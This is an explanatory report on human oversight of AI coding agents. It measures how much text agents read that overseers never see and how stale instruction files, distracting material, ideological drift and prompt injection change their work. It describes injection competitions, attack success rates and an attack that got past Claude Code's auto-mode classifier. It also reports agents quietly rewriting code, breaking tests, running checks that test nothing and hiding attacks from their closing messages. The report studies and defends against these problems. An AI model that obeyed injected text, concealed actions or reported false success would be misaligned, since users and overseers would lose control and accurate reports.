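# Human oversight of AI agents that read more than people can review

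## What an agent reads and what its overseer sees

An AI agent is an AI model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it finishes a task. The tools open files, run commands, search the web or send messages. Human oversight of an agent means that a person, the overseer, is responsible for noticing and stopping its mistakes and misconduct. The overseer is often just the user who typed the request.

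Human oversight assumes that the overseer knows roughly what went into the agent's decisions. This was mostly true of chatbots, because the user supplied most of the input. An agent gathers its own input, and to answer a one-sentence request it may read dozens of files, web pages and command results. Some of that text changes what the agent does next, occasionally because an outsider put it there to make the agent act against its user's wishes (an attack called prompt injection). No one reviews most of what the agent reads. Whether a person can still usefully oversee such a system depends first on how much the agent reads and how much of that appears on the overseer's screen.

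### One task from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex, the coding agent made by Bolin's employer, OpenAI. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. Before sending this request to the model, the Codex program puts other text in front of it: general instructions, a description of every available tool, a note on which folders the model may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user's settings and project files, and the name of the current folder.

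The model can then write either a final message or a tool call. Here it calls a command that prints the README. The program runs the command, adds the file's contents to the end of the document and sends the whole document back to the model, which can then call another tool. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, until the model writes a message without a tool call, in this case a single sentence reporting that it has added the diagram. The user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the next round starts with everything from the first one still in the document.

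Engineers call the period from a request to the agent's closing message a turn. The model's context is the text available to it at a given step. The closing message is a self-report, the agent's own account of what it did.

### What fills the context

Much of an agent's context is there before the user types anything. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. They ran every release in an empty folder with the same 21-character prompt, so nearly all the text they captured came from the agents' makers. In a recent release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the request was 74,078 characters long. Descriptions of 20 tools took up 57,346 of those characters, and the user's prompt made up 0.03% of the total. Across the latest releases of the five agents, requests ranged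 from 29,387 to 124,873 characters. These shares illustrate the starting point and do not estimate daily use, where users would write longer prompts and projects would add their own files.

Interfaces generally do not display this assembled text, and reading it once would not be enough because updates can change it. Paixão and colleagues found that 29% of updates did so, not counting changes to dates and version numbers. One update to Qwen Code, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, added 65,282 characters of tool descriptions.

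Nearly all the text an agent reads is low-salience, meaning that nothing in its appearance signals that it matters, even if it does. Examples include boilerplate, configuration files, page footers and tool descriptions. Few people would look for a rule about authorship in a tool description, but in 492 of 493 captured releases of Claude Code, the description of the tool that runs commands included an instruction to credit Claude as co-author in the notes that programmers attach to each saved change.

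Once work begins, the program adds tool results, such as file contents, command output and the text of web pages, to the same context as the maker's text and the user's words. Earlier turns stay there too. When the context nears the model's limit, the program compacts it by replacing the history with something shorter. In Codex, Bolin explains, the replacement includes an encrypted item that carries over the model's understanding of the conversation. The agent then works partly from material that its overseer could not read even with unlimited time.

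### What reaches the screen

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* is an interactive page that simulates a session with Claude Code, using representative token counts. A token is the unit in which models read and write text, about three quarters of an English word. A system prompt of 4,200 tokens loads first, followed by a 1,800-token file of project conventions, and the user sees neither. The user then types a 45-token request to fix a login bug, and the agent opens the file that handles logins. The terminal displays "Read auth.ts" while the model receives 2,400 tokens of code. These four items total 8,445 tokens, and the user sees only 45 of them in full, about half of one percent.

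The one-line notice is part of the trace, which is whatever an interface shows the overseer of the agent's steps, reasoning and sources. Claude Code's trace became less detailed in early 2026. Earlier versions had listed each file as the agent read it, with the number of lines. According to Tessl, a company that distributes add-ons for agents, an update replaced the list with a count of files and moved the details behind a keyboard shortcut. Some users disliked the change, and one wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had often known from the file names when to interrupt and supply missing information. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that a verbose mode still showed the full file paths.

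Anthropic also turned off summaries of the model's reasoning by default in interactive sessions. Cherny, again posting as bcherny, said that "most people don't look at it" and that leaving the summaries out made the program respond faster. His remark is not a measurement, but it complicates the users' complaint because, if he is right, restoring the fuller trace would help the minority who read it and change little for everyone else.

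An overseer who wants to know what an agent read can usually find out from its log. Claude Code and Codex each save a log of tool calls and their results, which is recorded automatically rather than written by the agent. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) collected such logs from 43 developers, mostly over the eight months to June 2026, and found the tool results stored as plain text, though Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt the model's reasoning.

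Being able to find out is a weak standard, however. In the rest of this report, "meaningful review" means review that catches faults at a known rate, by someone with the time and authority to act on them. The rate is hard to establish because a list of approvals looks the same whether the agent made no mistakes or the reviewer missed them all. Measuring it requires someone to insert faults on purpose and count how many the reviewer catches. The other conditions exclude reviewers who can't halt the work when they spot a problem, or who have only thirty seconds per decision.

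### How much agents read

*Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyses telemetry from 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent. The sessions came from 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. The telemetry held counts and timings but no text, so it cannot show what the agents read or whether they did the work well.

Agents, not users, started 87% of the calls to the model. The median call had 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens. On average, conversation history made up 48% of the input, tool messages 28%, the system prompt 14%, and project instructions and other material the rest. At three quarters of a word per token, 68,000 tokens is about 51,000 words, the length of a short novel, and any passage can affect the agent's next step.

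The total of prompt tokens across these calls overstates how much text the agent read, because the program sends the whole context again at every call. If the first call has P tokens and each later call adds another a tokens, the total after n calls is nP + a × n(n − 1)/2. With a 20,000-token start, 1,000 tokens added per call and six calls, the total is 135,000 prompt tokens, although the context never holds more than 25,000. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so long tasks produce very large totals.

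Controlled runs show the same inflation. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran each of eight models, all released in 2025, four times on the same 500 software problems. An average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. In their breakdown of Claude Sonnet 4.5's spending, re-read context was the largest item in every phase of the work. Some of the re-reading came from the agents' own actions. In the more expensive models, around half of all file operations were on a file the agent had already handled.

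The volume is also hard to predict, which is the greater problem for an overseer. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task differed up to thirtyfold in tokens, although the largest of four runs typically used about twice as many as the smallest. Experts' estimates of difficulty helped only a little. Of the tasks they had rated at under fifteen minutes of human work, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models' forecasts of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were consistently too low. An overseer therefore cannot reliably predict how much review time a task will need, and the agent's own estimate is likely to be too low.

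### How long the new text would take to read

A fairer estimate counts only the text that is new in each turn. To save computation, providers cache the part of the context that is unchanged since the last call, and they count cached tokens separately, which makes this estimate possible. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 582,500 prompt tokens per turn, of which 545,300 came from the cache. The difference is about 37,000 tokens, or roughly 28,000 words.

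The standard source on reading speed is Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), a review of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. He estimates that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, 28,000 words take just under two hours to read, while the mean Copilot turn lasted 6.6 minutes.

Two hours is an upper bound for the new text, because uncached tokens also include old text whose cache has expired. When a user pauses for more than a few minutes, the provider may discard the stored context, and all the old text then counts as uncached at the next call. In the Copilot data, the cached share fell to 55% at the start of a new turn and to 8% after a change of model. Zhu and colleagues found that only 19% of the uncached tokens in their logs were new to the session; the rest was old text that the system had to process again.

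Their logs hold 430.2 million new tokens across roughly 39,000 requests, or about 11,000 tokens per request. That many tokens would take 35 minutes to read, but the mean response time was 4.3 minutes.

| Basis of the estimate | New tokens per turn | Words | Reading time | Mean length of turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, all uncached text (upper bound) | 37,000 | 28,000 | 117 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
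| Copilot, if 19% of uncached text is new, as in Zhu and colleagues | 7,100 | 5,300 | 22 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Claude Code and Codex, logs of Zhu and colleagues | 11,000 | 8,200 | 35 minutes | 4.3 minutes |

The middle row deserves the least weight because it applies a percentage from one set of products to another. Still, all three rows show a gap too large for faster reading to close. Education Progress, drawing on Brysbaert's review, gives a range of 175 to 300 words a minute for most adults. At those speeds, the Copilot figure falls between about an hour and a half and two hours forty minutes. Code and command output are not ordinary prose, so the rule of three quarters of a word per token fits them badly. The times also cover only reading the text, not checking it.

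The Copilot paper gives inconsistent token counts. The median turn has 227,600 prompt tokens in the summary table but 160,200 in the running text, and the weekly total is 95 trillion tokens in the abstract but 44.9 trillion in the dataset table. The calculation above uses none of these numbers, but the discrepancies roughly indicate how far off its inputs could be. Dividing each weekly total by the 95.1 million turns in the dataset table, and keeping the same cached share, gives a range of 30,000 to 64,000 uncached tokens per turn instead of 37,000.

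More important for everyday use, the agent's reading is concentrated in a minority of long turns, so the mean does not describe a typical turn. Half of all Copilot turns finished within 63 seconds, and a fifth used no tools. A user who asks a question and gets an answer can easily follow the exchange. In the long turns, the agent also works longest without anyone stepping in.

An overseer could read after the turn has ended, but the pauses are short. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median wait before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, enough time to read about 330 words. Liu and colleagues report a median pause between Copilot turns of 2.9 minutes in one place and 25 minutes in another, enough for about 700 or 6,000 words. These word counts assume that the user spends the whole pause reading.

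The upper bound is also too low in one sense. Cached tokens are those that the provider's machines have processed before, but the overseer may never have read them. Someone who skipped the tool results in the first turn still has not read them by the third, and they are still in the context. Users themselves contribute very little of the new text. Of the new tokens that Zhu and colleagues counted, 93% arrived in steps that followed a tool result and only 7% in steps that began with a message from the user.

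Heavy reading does not seem to be limited to coding agents, which work in large folders of text. The one comparable measure from office work comes from *kw-bench* (2026), in which four agent programs handled business documents, including a memo and a process note. Over the run, the program with the least tool output returned 277,000 characters to its model, which at six characters a word is more than three hours of reading. Codex returned 3.75 million characters and Claude Code 6.78 million. Claude Code's total overstates the amount of text because it includes PDFs that it sent several times as page images. Even so, much of the difference between programs came from their default settings for what to send back, which few buyers would think of as a decision about oversight.

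### Ways to close the gap

Oversight can work even when people don't review everything an agent reads. A manager does not reread every document that an employee consulted, and a programmer can judge a change to the code by reading the change and running the tests. Checking the finished work is effective when faults show up in it. It is much less effective when the harm comes from something the agent did along the way, such as sending a message or deleting a file, or when the finished work looks sound but relies on a sentence in a document that no person opened.

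Because overseers cannot read everything, developers have proposed three ways to select what overseers see. Summaries replace the record with a shorter account, often one that the agent itself writes. Flags automatically mark passages or steps for the overseer's attention. Provenance labels are machine-readable marks that record where a piece of text came from and how far the system should trust it. Each can cut hours of reading to minutes, but the overseer must then trust whatever wrote the summary, raised the flag or attached the label. If that mechanism misses an important passage, the overseer gets no warning.

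Existing agents already have a crude provenance label. Every message in the context has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", which is supposed to show whose message it is. Paixão and colleagues found that these roles don't reliably show who wrote the text. Qwen Code and Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, both put their own text into messages with the user role. Both also sometimes insert a reply in the model's name, "Got it. Thanks for the context!", which the model never wrote.

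## How unreviewed text changes what an agent does

Text that an agent reads but its overseer doesn't see matters only if it changes the agent's work. Text that is wrong, out of date or irrelevant can do this without anyone intending it. A long stretch of one-sided material can gradually shift a model's answers, even if no single passage is responsible. In prompt injection, an outsider deliberately writes text to change what the agent does. These kinds of influence leave different traces for an overseer to find, and some leave almost none.

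### Outdated instructions

Many software projects keep an instruction file for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes the project's commands, layout and conventions. The agent's program loads this file at the start of every session, even if no one has checked it recently. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of these files had never changed since they were first saved.

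Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code followed another. For each kind of convention, the file and the code swapped sides in some projects, so a model's default preference could not explain the result. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project in two runs. Across these 160 runs, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the instruction file and 4.2% followed the code.

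Claude Code usually followed the file, but it mentioned the conflict in its closing message in 79 of 80 runs. An overseer who read those messages could have corrected the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to fit the file, and 17 of those rewrites broke the project's original tests.

Xu and Wu's explanation is that the agent's program delivers the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority to protect against prompt injection. If they are right, this protection also makes an instruction written in good faith harder to overrule once it is outdated. In a further 160 runs, they added one sentence to the user's own settings that gave existing code precedence and asked the agent to list any conflicts. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and both agents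 reported conflicts in every run.

These projects contained a conflict at every choice, so the 90% measures obedience when a conflict exists, not how often real files cause trouble. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary work in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. They found three lines in active open-source projects that had been correct until the code changed: a test command, the location of a file and a procedure for adding a component. They planted bugs and had Claude Code fix them in 732 runs, with the line left stale, corrected or removed. Agents acted on the stale command in 78 of 80 runs and on the stale procedure in 55 of 80. They never used the stale location in 84 runs, because no task required that file.

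The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether they had the stale test command or the corrected one. The stale command mainly affected how they checked their work. It pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests, and because of how the agents had shortened its output, the system reported success. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check after the fix tested nothing in 19 of the 40 runs with the stale command and in none of the 40 with the corrected one. The agents usually noticed and ran real tests within a few calls, but an overseer watching the trace would have seen a test command that finished without an error.

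Instruction files also affect which tools agents use and how much the agents cost to run. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. The file may not account for the whole difference, because projects that name a tool are also more likely to depend on it. Having a file raised costs by over 20% on average but did not significantly change the share of tasks solved.

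### Irrelevant and misleading material

Text that contains no instruction or claim can still change a model's answer. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and sampled 20 answers to each question with the made-up words and 20 without. Average accuracy hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, it moved by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, but gains on some cancelled losses on others. On one multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 10.0 points for GPT-5.5, after a correction for chance.

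On the questions from that benchmark where GPT-5.4 did much worse, 62% of the new errors were calculation mistakes. Random web pages also made its answers unstable. However, the main tests used standalone questions and little or no reasoning, and most people don't run agents that way. Even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced the effect in GPT-5.4, and at a high level the calculation errors largely disappeared. Other errors remained, such as solving the wrong problem.

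Plausible but misleading documents do more damage than nonsense. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports average declines in performance of about 9% to nearly 80%, depending on the model, when distracting material enters the context. It also found that giving models an agent's tools helped when the material was clean but made them do worse than the plain models when distractors were present, partly because the agents treated tool output as reliable. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), which tested three open models on contexts of 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of misleading documents caused most of the loss, and adding more made little further difference. If agents behave the same way, an overseer would have little reason to trust an agent's work just because nine tenths of the material it read was sound.

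The amount of text a model reads also affects its performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy falls as input grows, even when the input contains almost nothing distracting, though it falls less in commercial models than in small open ones. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) gave models a task along with between 50 and 100 irrelevant documents. GPT-5 and two Claude models performed about equally well with 50, but with 100, GPT-5 scored 0.377 out of 1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.256. Zhang and colleagues measured small average changes in newer models, which suggests that the effect sizes from these 2025 models are out of date.

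### Gradual drift

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reading changes a model's opinions. The researchers asked six models 51 political survey questions, had them read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, and asked the questions again. The share of stated positions that changed ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each available tool implied a political stance, and the choice of tool changed in 9.1% to 25.6% of cases.

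Geng and colleagues' best-known figure, a 54.7% shift for GPT-5, comes from a different experiment, in which another model argued against it for ten rounds. The relevant results for unreviewed text are those from reading. When the models did their own web research instead, their stated positions moved less, by 1.7% to 10.8%. The researchers attribute the smaller shift to research agents keeping short excerpts rather than whole documents.

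Stated positions generally moved towards the politics of the text, and longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. Ordinary variation between two answers from the same model could explain some of the changes, but not these patterns.

In a small follow-up, researchers took a selection of texts and topics on which conservative reading had changed 90% of Grok 4's positions, and blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic. The figure stayed at 90%. This is the most awkward result for an overseer, because a reviewer looking for the responsible passage might have found nothing to remove. It is not conclusive, since a book has thousands of sentences and much of the argument could have survived. In DeepSeek-V3.1, which had shifted much less, the same treatment cut the change from 16.7% to 6.7%. Political questions also have no correct answer, so a model's judgement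 of a supplier or a medical study may be steadier.

### Prompt injection

The security company Gray Swan ran a public prompt injection competition with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's closing message gave the user no sign of it, so a person who read only that message would have missed it. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker would often lack.

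Newer models have done much better on fixed tests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In auto mode, an automated classifier reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Codex's auto-review is similar. The unguarded modes let the agent act without such checks.

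| Agent and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% (none of 720) |
| The latest Claude models, unguarded | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

The second row shows that the Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test could show little about what auto mode adds. The comparison with Codex is also imperfect, because Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, without the safeguards in each company's browser extension, and because OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

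Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But these were 72 scenarios repeated, and if repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 observations and the limit rises to about 4%. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike those tested. The evaluators had tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would keep adjusting an attack to the current one. Even at 0.4% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would give an attacker a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. VentureBeat's comparison of developers' disclosures lists published success rates for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, that range from 0% to 78.6% depending on where the attack arrives, with results for up to 200 attempts.

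Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may consist largely of one attack repeated, which would make it a narrower test than its size suggests. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, which would not catch reworded copies.

The day after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) doubted that any such classifier could stop an attack that looks like a routine setup step. Less than three weeks later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate at 80%. That rate is compatible with the score of 0 out of 720, because the fixed set did not contain Rehberger's attack. *FrontierBreach*, by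 the security company PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in the subject, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it covers, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Why skimming the same page may not help

People skim for what seems relevant and use layout to decide what to skip. A model computes its next step from the whole context, including the parts a person would skip. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces part of the problem with irrelevant text to attention heads, the components that control how much a model draws on each earlier token. In some heads, attention to an irrelevant statement coincided with weaker support for the correct answer.

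Even close reading would not have revealed which questions the made-up words would affect. Zhang and colleagues found that the questions affected in one model did not correlate with those affected in another, so the effect depended on the particular model as much as on the text.

Stale instructions are hard to spot because they look like current ones. To recognise the faulty test command, a reader had to know that the folder had moved. People or agents edited the three files that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied 2, 13 and 4 more times after the lines became outdated, but left those lines unchanged. The trace was little help either, since agents cited the instruction file before acting on the stale line in only 2 of 133 runs.

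### Whether reviewing actions is enough

None of this proves that people have to review what agents read. Most unread text has no visible effect, and agents often recover when it does. Mehtiyev and colleagues' agents got past the stale line in 130 of 133 cases. Agents are also getting better at resisting attacks. The Decoder reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

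The best argument against reviewing inputs is that text in the context does no damage by itself. To delete a database or leak a password, the agent has to call a tool, and there are far fewer tool calls than words. A check on the deletion also works whether a stale file, gradual drift or an attacker prompted it. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the people caught 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of those run in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

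For destructive commands and data leaks, this is a strong case, and it suggests that reading everything is a poor use of an overseer's time. It does not show that checking actions alone is enough, because auto mode's results also depend on scanning incoming text for signs of an attack and warning the model. A reviewer of actions also has to understand what an action will do. Willison writes that in a few of Rehberger's runs, auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code.

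The argument fails for faults that involve no suspicious action. If misleading material biases a recommendation, or a calculation goes wrong, the agent still only writes the answer the user asked for. Trajectory Labs counted an attack as successful only if it would have led to irreversible harm such as data theft or fraud, so its results would not have included an attack that only biased a recommendation. The shifts that Geng and colleagues measured would also pass a review of actions, because every tool the models could choose was legitimate.

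Checking the result catches some of these faults. The original tests exposed 17 of Codex's 20 rewrites, and an overseer can redo a calculation if the inputs are available. Recommendations can't be tested this way, so an overseer has to check them against at least some of the sources. Omissions are even harder to catch. In one of the competition's scenarios, an agent sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Marking email as read is a normal part of that job, and the user would have to open the inbox to find out what was missing.

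## Field records of who reads boilerplate

Software licences and company reports are easy to overlook, like most of what an agent reads. Websites have logged who opened them when no researcher had asked anyone to. These logs are relevant to two hopes about oversight: that a few careful readers could protect everyone else, and that people read more when the text is harder to miss or their own money is at stake.

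### Software buyers and their licences

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and most of those who opened it read no more than a small part.

An earlier version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), had a smaller sample of 45,091 households and 66 companies but describes the method in detail. The households belonged to a panel of people who had installed a program that recorded every page they visited and how long they stayed. The researchers used the records for January 2007 and kept only companies that let shoppers open the licence before buying but didn't make them agree to it. They counted anyone who spent even one second on the licence page as a reader,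 so they probably overestimated how many people read it.

Of 120,545 visits to at least two pages of a paid software seller's site, 55 (0.05%) included the licence page. Some of those visitors were probably not shopping, so the researchers also looked at people who had begun to pay. When they combined each person's visits to a seller over the month, 6 of the 3,534 combined records (0.17%) included the licence page. In the broader group, the median time on that page was 29 seconds. The average licence had 2,277 words, and a person reading at Brysbaert's average speed could read about 115 of them in that time.

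Shoppers could have learned about the terms elsewhere, so the researchers also checked visits to 25 popular consumer and technology sites. In 148,552 sessions, three people opened a page with information about licences. One looked at a mock licence, and the other two downloaded a program that scans licences for worrying terms, much like the flags developers now propose for agents.

Evidence from outside the panel also suggests that few people read licence terms. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* reports that about 2,500 people installing software spent a median of six seconds on the licence screen. The company PC Pitstop once offered a $1,000 prize in the text of its own licence, and nobody claimed it for four months, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*.

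Browsing records don't show why people skipped the licence, and skipping it may have been sensible. Buyers can't negotiate the terms, disputes are rare, and the median price of a retailer's main product was about $64. Shoppers opened licences somewhat more often for free software and for companies with lower revenue, which suggests suspicion prompted some of the reading. Reading out of suspicion is little help when nothing seems suspicious. An agent's overseer has more reason to read than a shopper does, because the overseer can stop the work and a missed sentence may cost far more than $64.

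### Whether a few readers can protect everyone

Low readership would matter less if the few readers protected the rest. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made this argument about contract terms in 1979, now known as the informed-minority hypothesis. If careful buyers refuse products with bad terms, and the seller can't tell them apart from other buyers, the seller may do better by offering good terms to everyone. Courts have relied on this reasoning. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Easterbrook enforced a software licence on the grounds that competition among vendors protects consumers.

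The share of shoppers who must read the terms before good ones are worth offering depends on what good terms cost the seller. Let *r* be the share who read, *p* the price and *c* the extra cost of good terms per sale. Suppose every reader refuses bad terms and the seller has no other costs. Good terms then earn *p* − *c* from every shopper, while bad terms earn *p* from the share 1 − *r* who don't read. Good terms are at least as profitable only if *p* − *c* is at least (1 − *r*)*p*, or equivalently if *r* is at least *c*/*p*.

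Bakos and colleagues used maintenance and support as their example and put its cost at about 20% of the price. For a seller to gain from offering it, at least 20% of shoppers would have to read the licence, roughly 200 times the share who opened it. With one reader in 1,000, the seller of a $50 program would gain from better terms only if they cost less than five cents per sale. Some terms, such as a fairer clause on resolving disputes, may be that cheap, so the hypothesis could still hold for them. However, the calculation favours the hypothesis by assuming that every reader refuses bad terms. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that people who read a licence were just as likely to buy when it was one-sided.

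For agents, the closest parallel to a standard contract is the text that a maker puts in front of every user's model. One person can inspect it for everyone, as Paixão and colleagues did, but would have to repeat the inspection because updates often change the text. The few people who inspect it would have little effect on sales, but they could create bad publicity. In February 2009, a consumer site noticed that Facebook had changed its terms of use to its users' disadvantage. Major news outlets picked up the story, and Facebook changed the terms again. If one or two in 1,000 of the 3.2 million Copilot users in Liu and colleagues' data inspected what their agent read, that would be 3,200 to 6,400 people, more than enough to start a similar story.

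This protection does not extend to material that only one user's agent reads. Outsiders cannot see a stale instruction file in a company's private code or an email that an attacker sends to a single inbox. The informed-minority hypothesis also assumes that sellers can't single out the people who don't read, but an attacker can choose a target who is unlikely to look. Malicious text on a popular web page is an intermediate case. One careful overseer could protect many others by recognising and reporting the attack, but only if someone then blocks the page before more agents read it.

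### Making the text harder to miss

In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), Marotta-Wurgler used data on 47,399 households and 81 software retailers to test whether shoppers read licences more often when they are harder to miss. At 56 of the retailers, shoppers could buy without noticing the link to the licence. At another 22, they had to click "I agree" next to the link.

| Visits counted as shopping | Optional link | "I agree" required |
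|---|---|---|
| At least two pages | 40 of 120,545 (0.03%) | 8 of 11,184 (0.07%) |
| At least five pages | 37 of 67,769 (0.05%) | 7 of 4,513 (0.16%) |
| Began to pay | 4 of 4,485 (0.09%) | 2 of 381 (0.52%) |
| Began to pay, visits combined over the month | 4 of 2,786 (0.14%) | 3 of 205 (1.46%) |

Requiring agreement raised the share of shoppers who opened the licence by an average of 0.36 percentage points across six ways of counting visits, or one extra reader in 278 shoppers. The largest difference, in the bottom row, depends on three people. When Marotta-Wurgler controlled for differences between sellers, products and shoppers, the increase became a slight decrease under the broader definitions of shopping and was not statistically significant among people who had begun to pay.

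This study is not an independent replication, because it uses the same panel and month as the earlier study and includes all 56 of the earlier study's paid software retailers. The two papers give slightly different counts of licence openings for the same number of visits, 55 and 40, but both are so small that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

The remaining three retailers displayed the whole licence on the checkout page. The median visitor spent 65 seconds on that page, where shoppers also had to enter personal or payment details. Reading the licence alone would have taken more than eight minutes.

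Agents' permission prompts are often designed much like these checkout pages, with text the user can ignore beside a button that lets the work continue.

### Investors and annual reports

Investors have far more to lose than software shoppers, and some read company reports for a living. US companies must file these reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and tend to reuse much of the previous year's text, so a reader can easily miss a change. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) tested whether share prices respond when companies change the wording.

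The working paper (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) gives the example of Baxter, a medical products company that filed its 2009 report in February 2010. Baxter mentioned its Colleague infusion pump 79 times, up from 28 in the previous report, and added the word "substantial" to a warning about possible additional charges. The share price barely moved for two months. Then the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening their oversight of infusion pumps and, soon afterwards, that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

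To find out whether this was typical, the researchers compared each annual and quarterly report from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report for the same period a year earlier. One of their four measures was Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.83.

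Each month, the researchers ranked companies by how much the wording of their reports had changed. They then simulated a portfolio that bought shares in the fifth of companies with the fewest changes and bet against the fifth with the most. A company entered the portfolio in the month after it released its report and stayed for three months. If prices had already reflected the changes in wording, the portfolio should have earned no unusual return.

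Instead, it earned 34 to 58 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month after adjustment for standard risk factors, or up to 7% a year. These figures weight companies by market value, so small companies have little effect on them. The paper's headline figure of 188 basis points a month comes from a narrower test that weighted companies equally and compared only their risk-factor sections. Cohen and colleagues call their results for individual sections "suggestive but not definitive". Their table also lists this result as 0.02 among figures in per cent, which would be two basis points, so they seem not to have converted that row to per cent.

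Prices did not detectably react when the reports came out. The returns built up over the next six months and did not reverse, which suggests that investors had missed real information at first rather than overreacting later.

Share prices alone can't show how many people noticed the changes in the reports. *Attentive Options Traders* (2026) suggests that some investors do act on changed wording, by trading options that pay off when a share falls. The paper attributes the slow response of share prices to obstacles to trading. Cohen and colleagues doubt that such obstacles explain their result, because the companies with the most changes were larger on average than those with the fewest and cost slightly less to bet against.

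About a third of the reports flagged changes for readers with phrases such as "compared to last year" near financial terms. The portfolio earned 9 basis points a month among companies that did this, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 53 among the others. Investors may have noticed changes more readily when the text pointed to them. But a rough calculation from the paper's statistics suggests that the difference between 9 and 53 could be due to chance, and companies that write such comparisons may differ in other ways.

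Later tests give only indirect support. *Textual analysis in stock picking* found a similar pattern, but in newspaper articles about companies. Trading signals also tend to weaken over time. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) examined signals based on accounting figures. From 2011 to 2022, signals based on changes in long-term debt earned 25% of their earlier average return, and those based on changes in inventories earned 47%. The sample in *Lazy Prices* ends in 2014, so the returns it reports may overstate what investors miss today.

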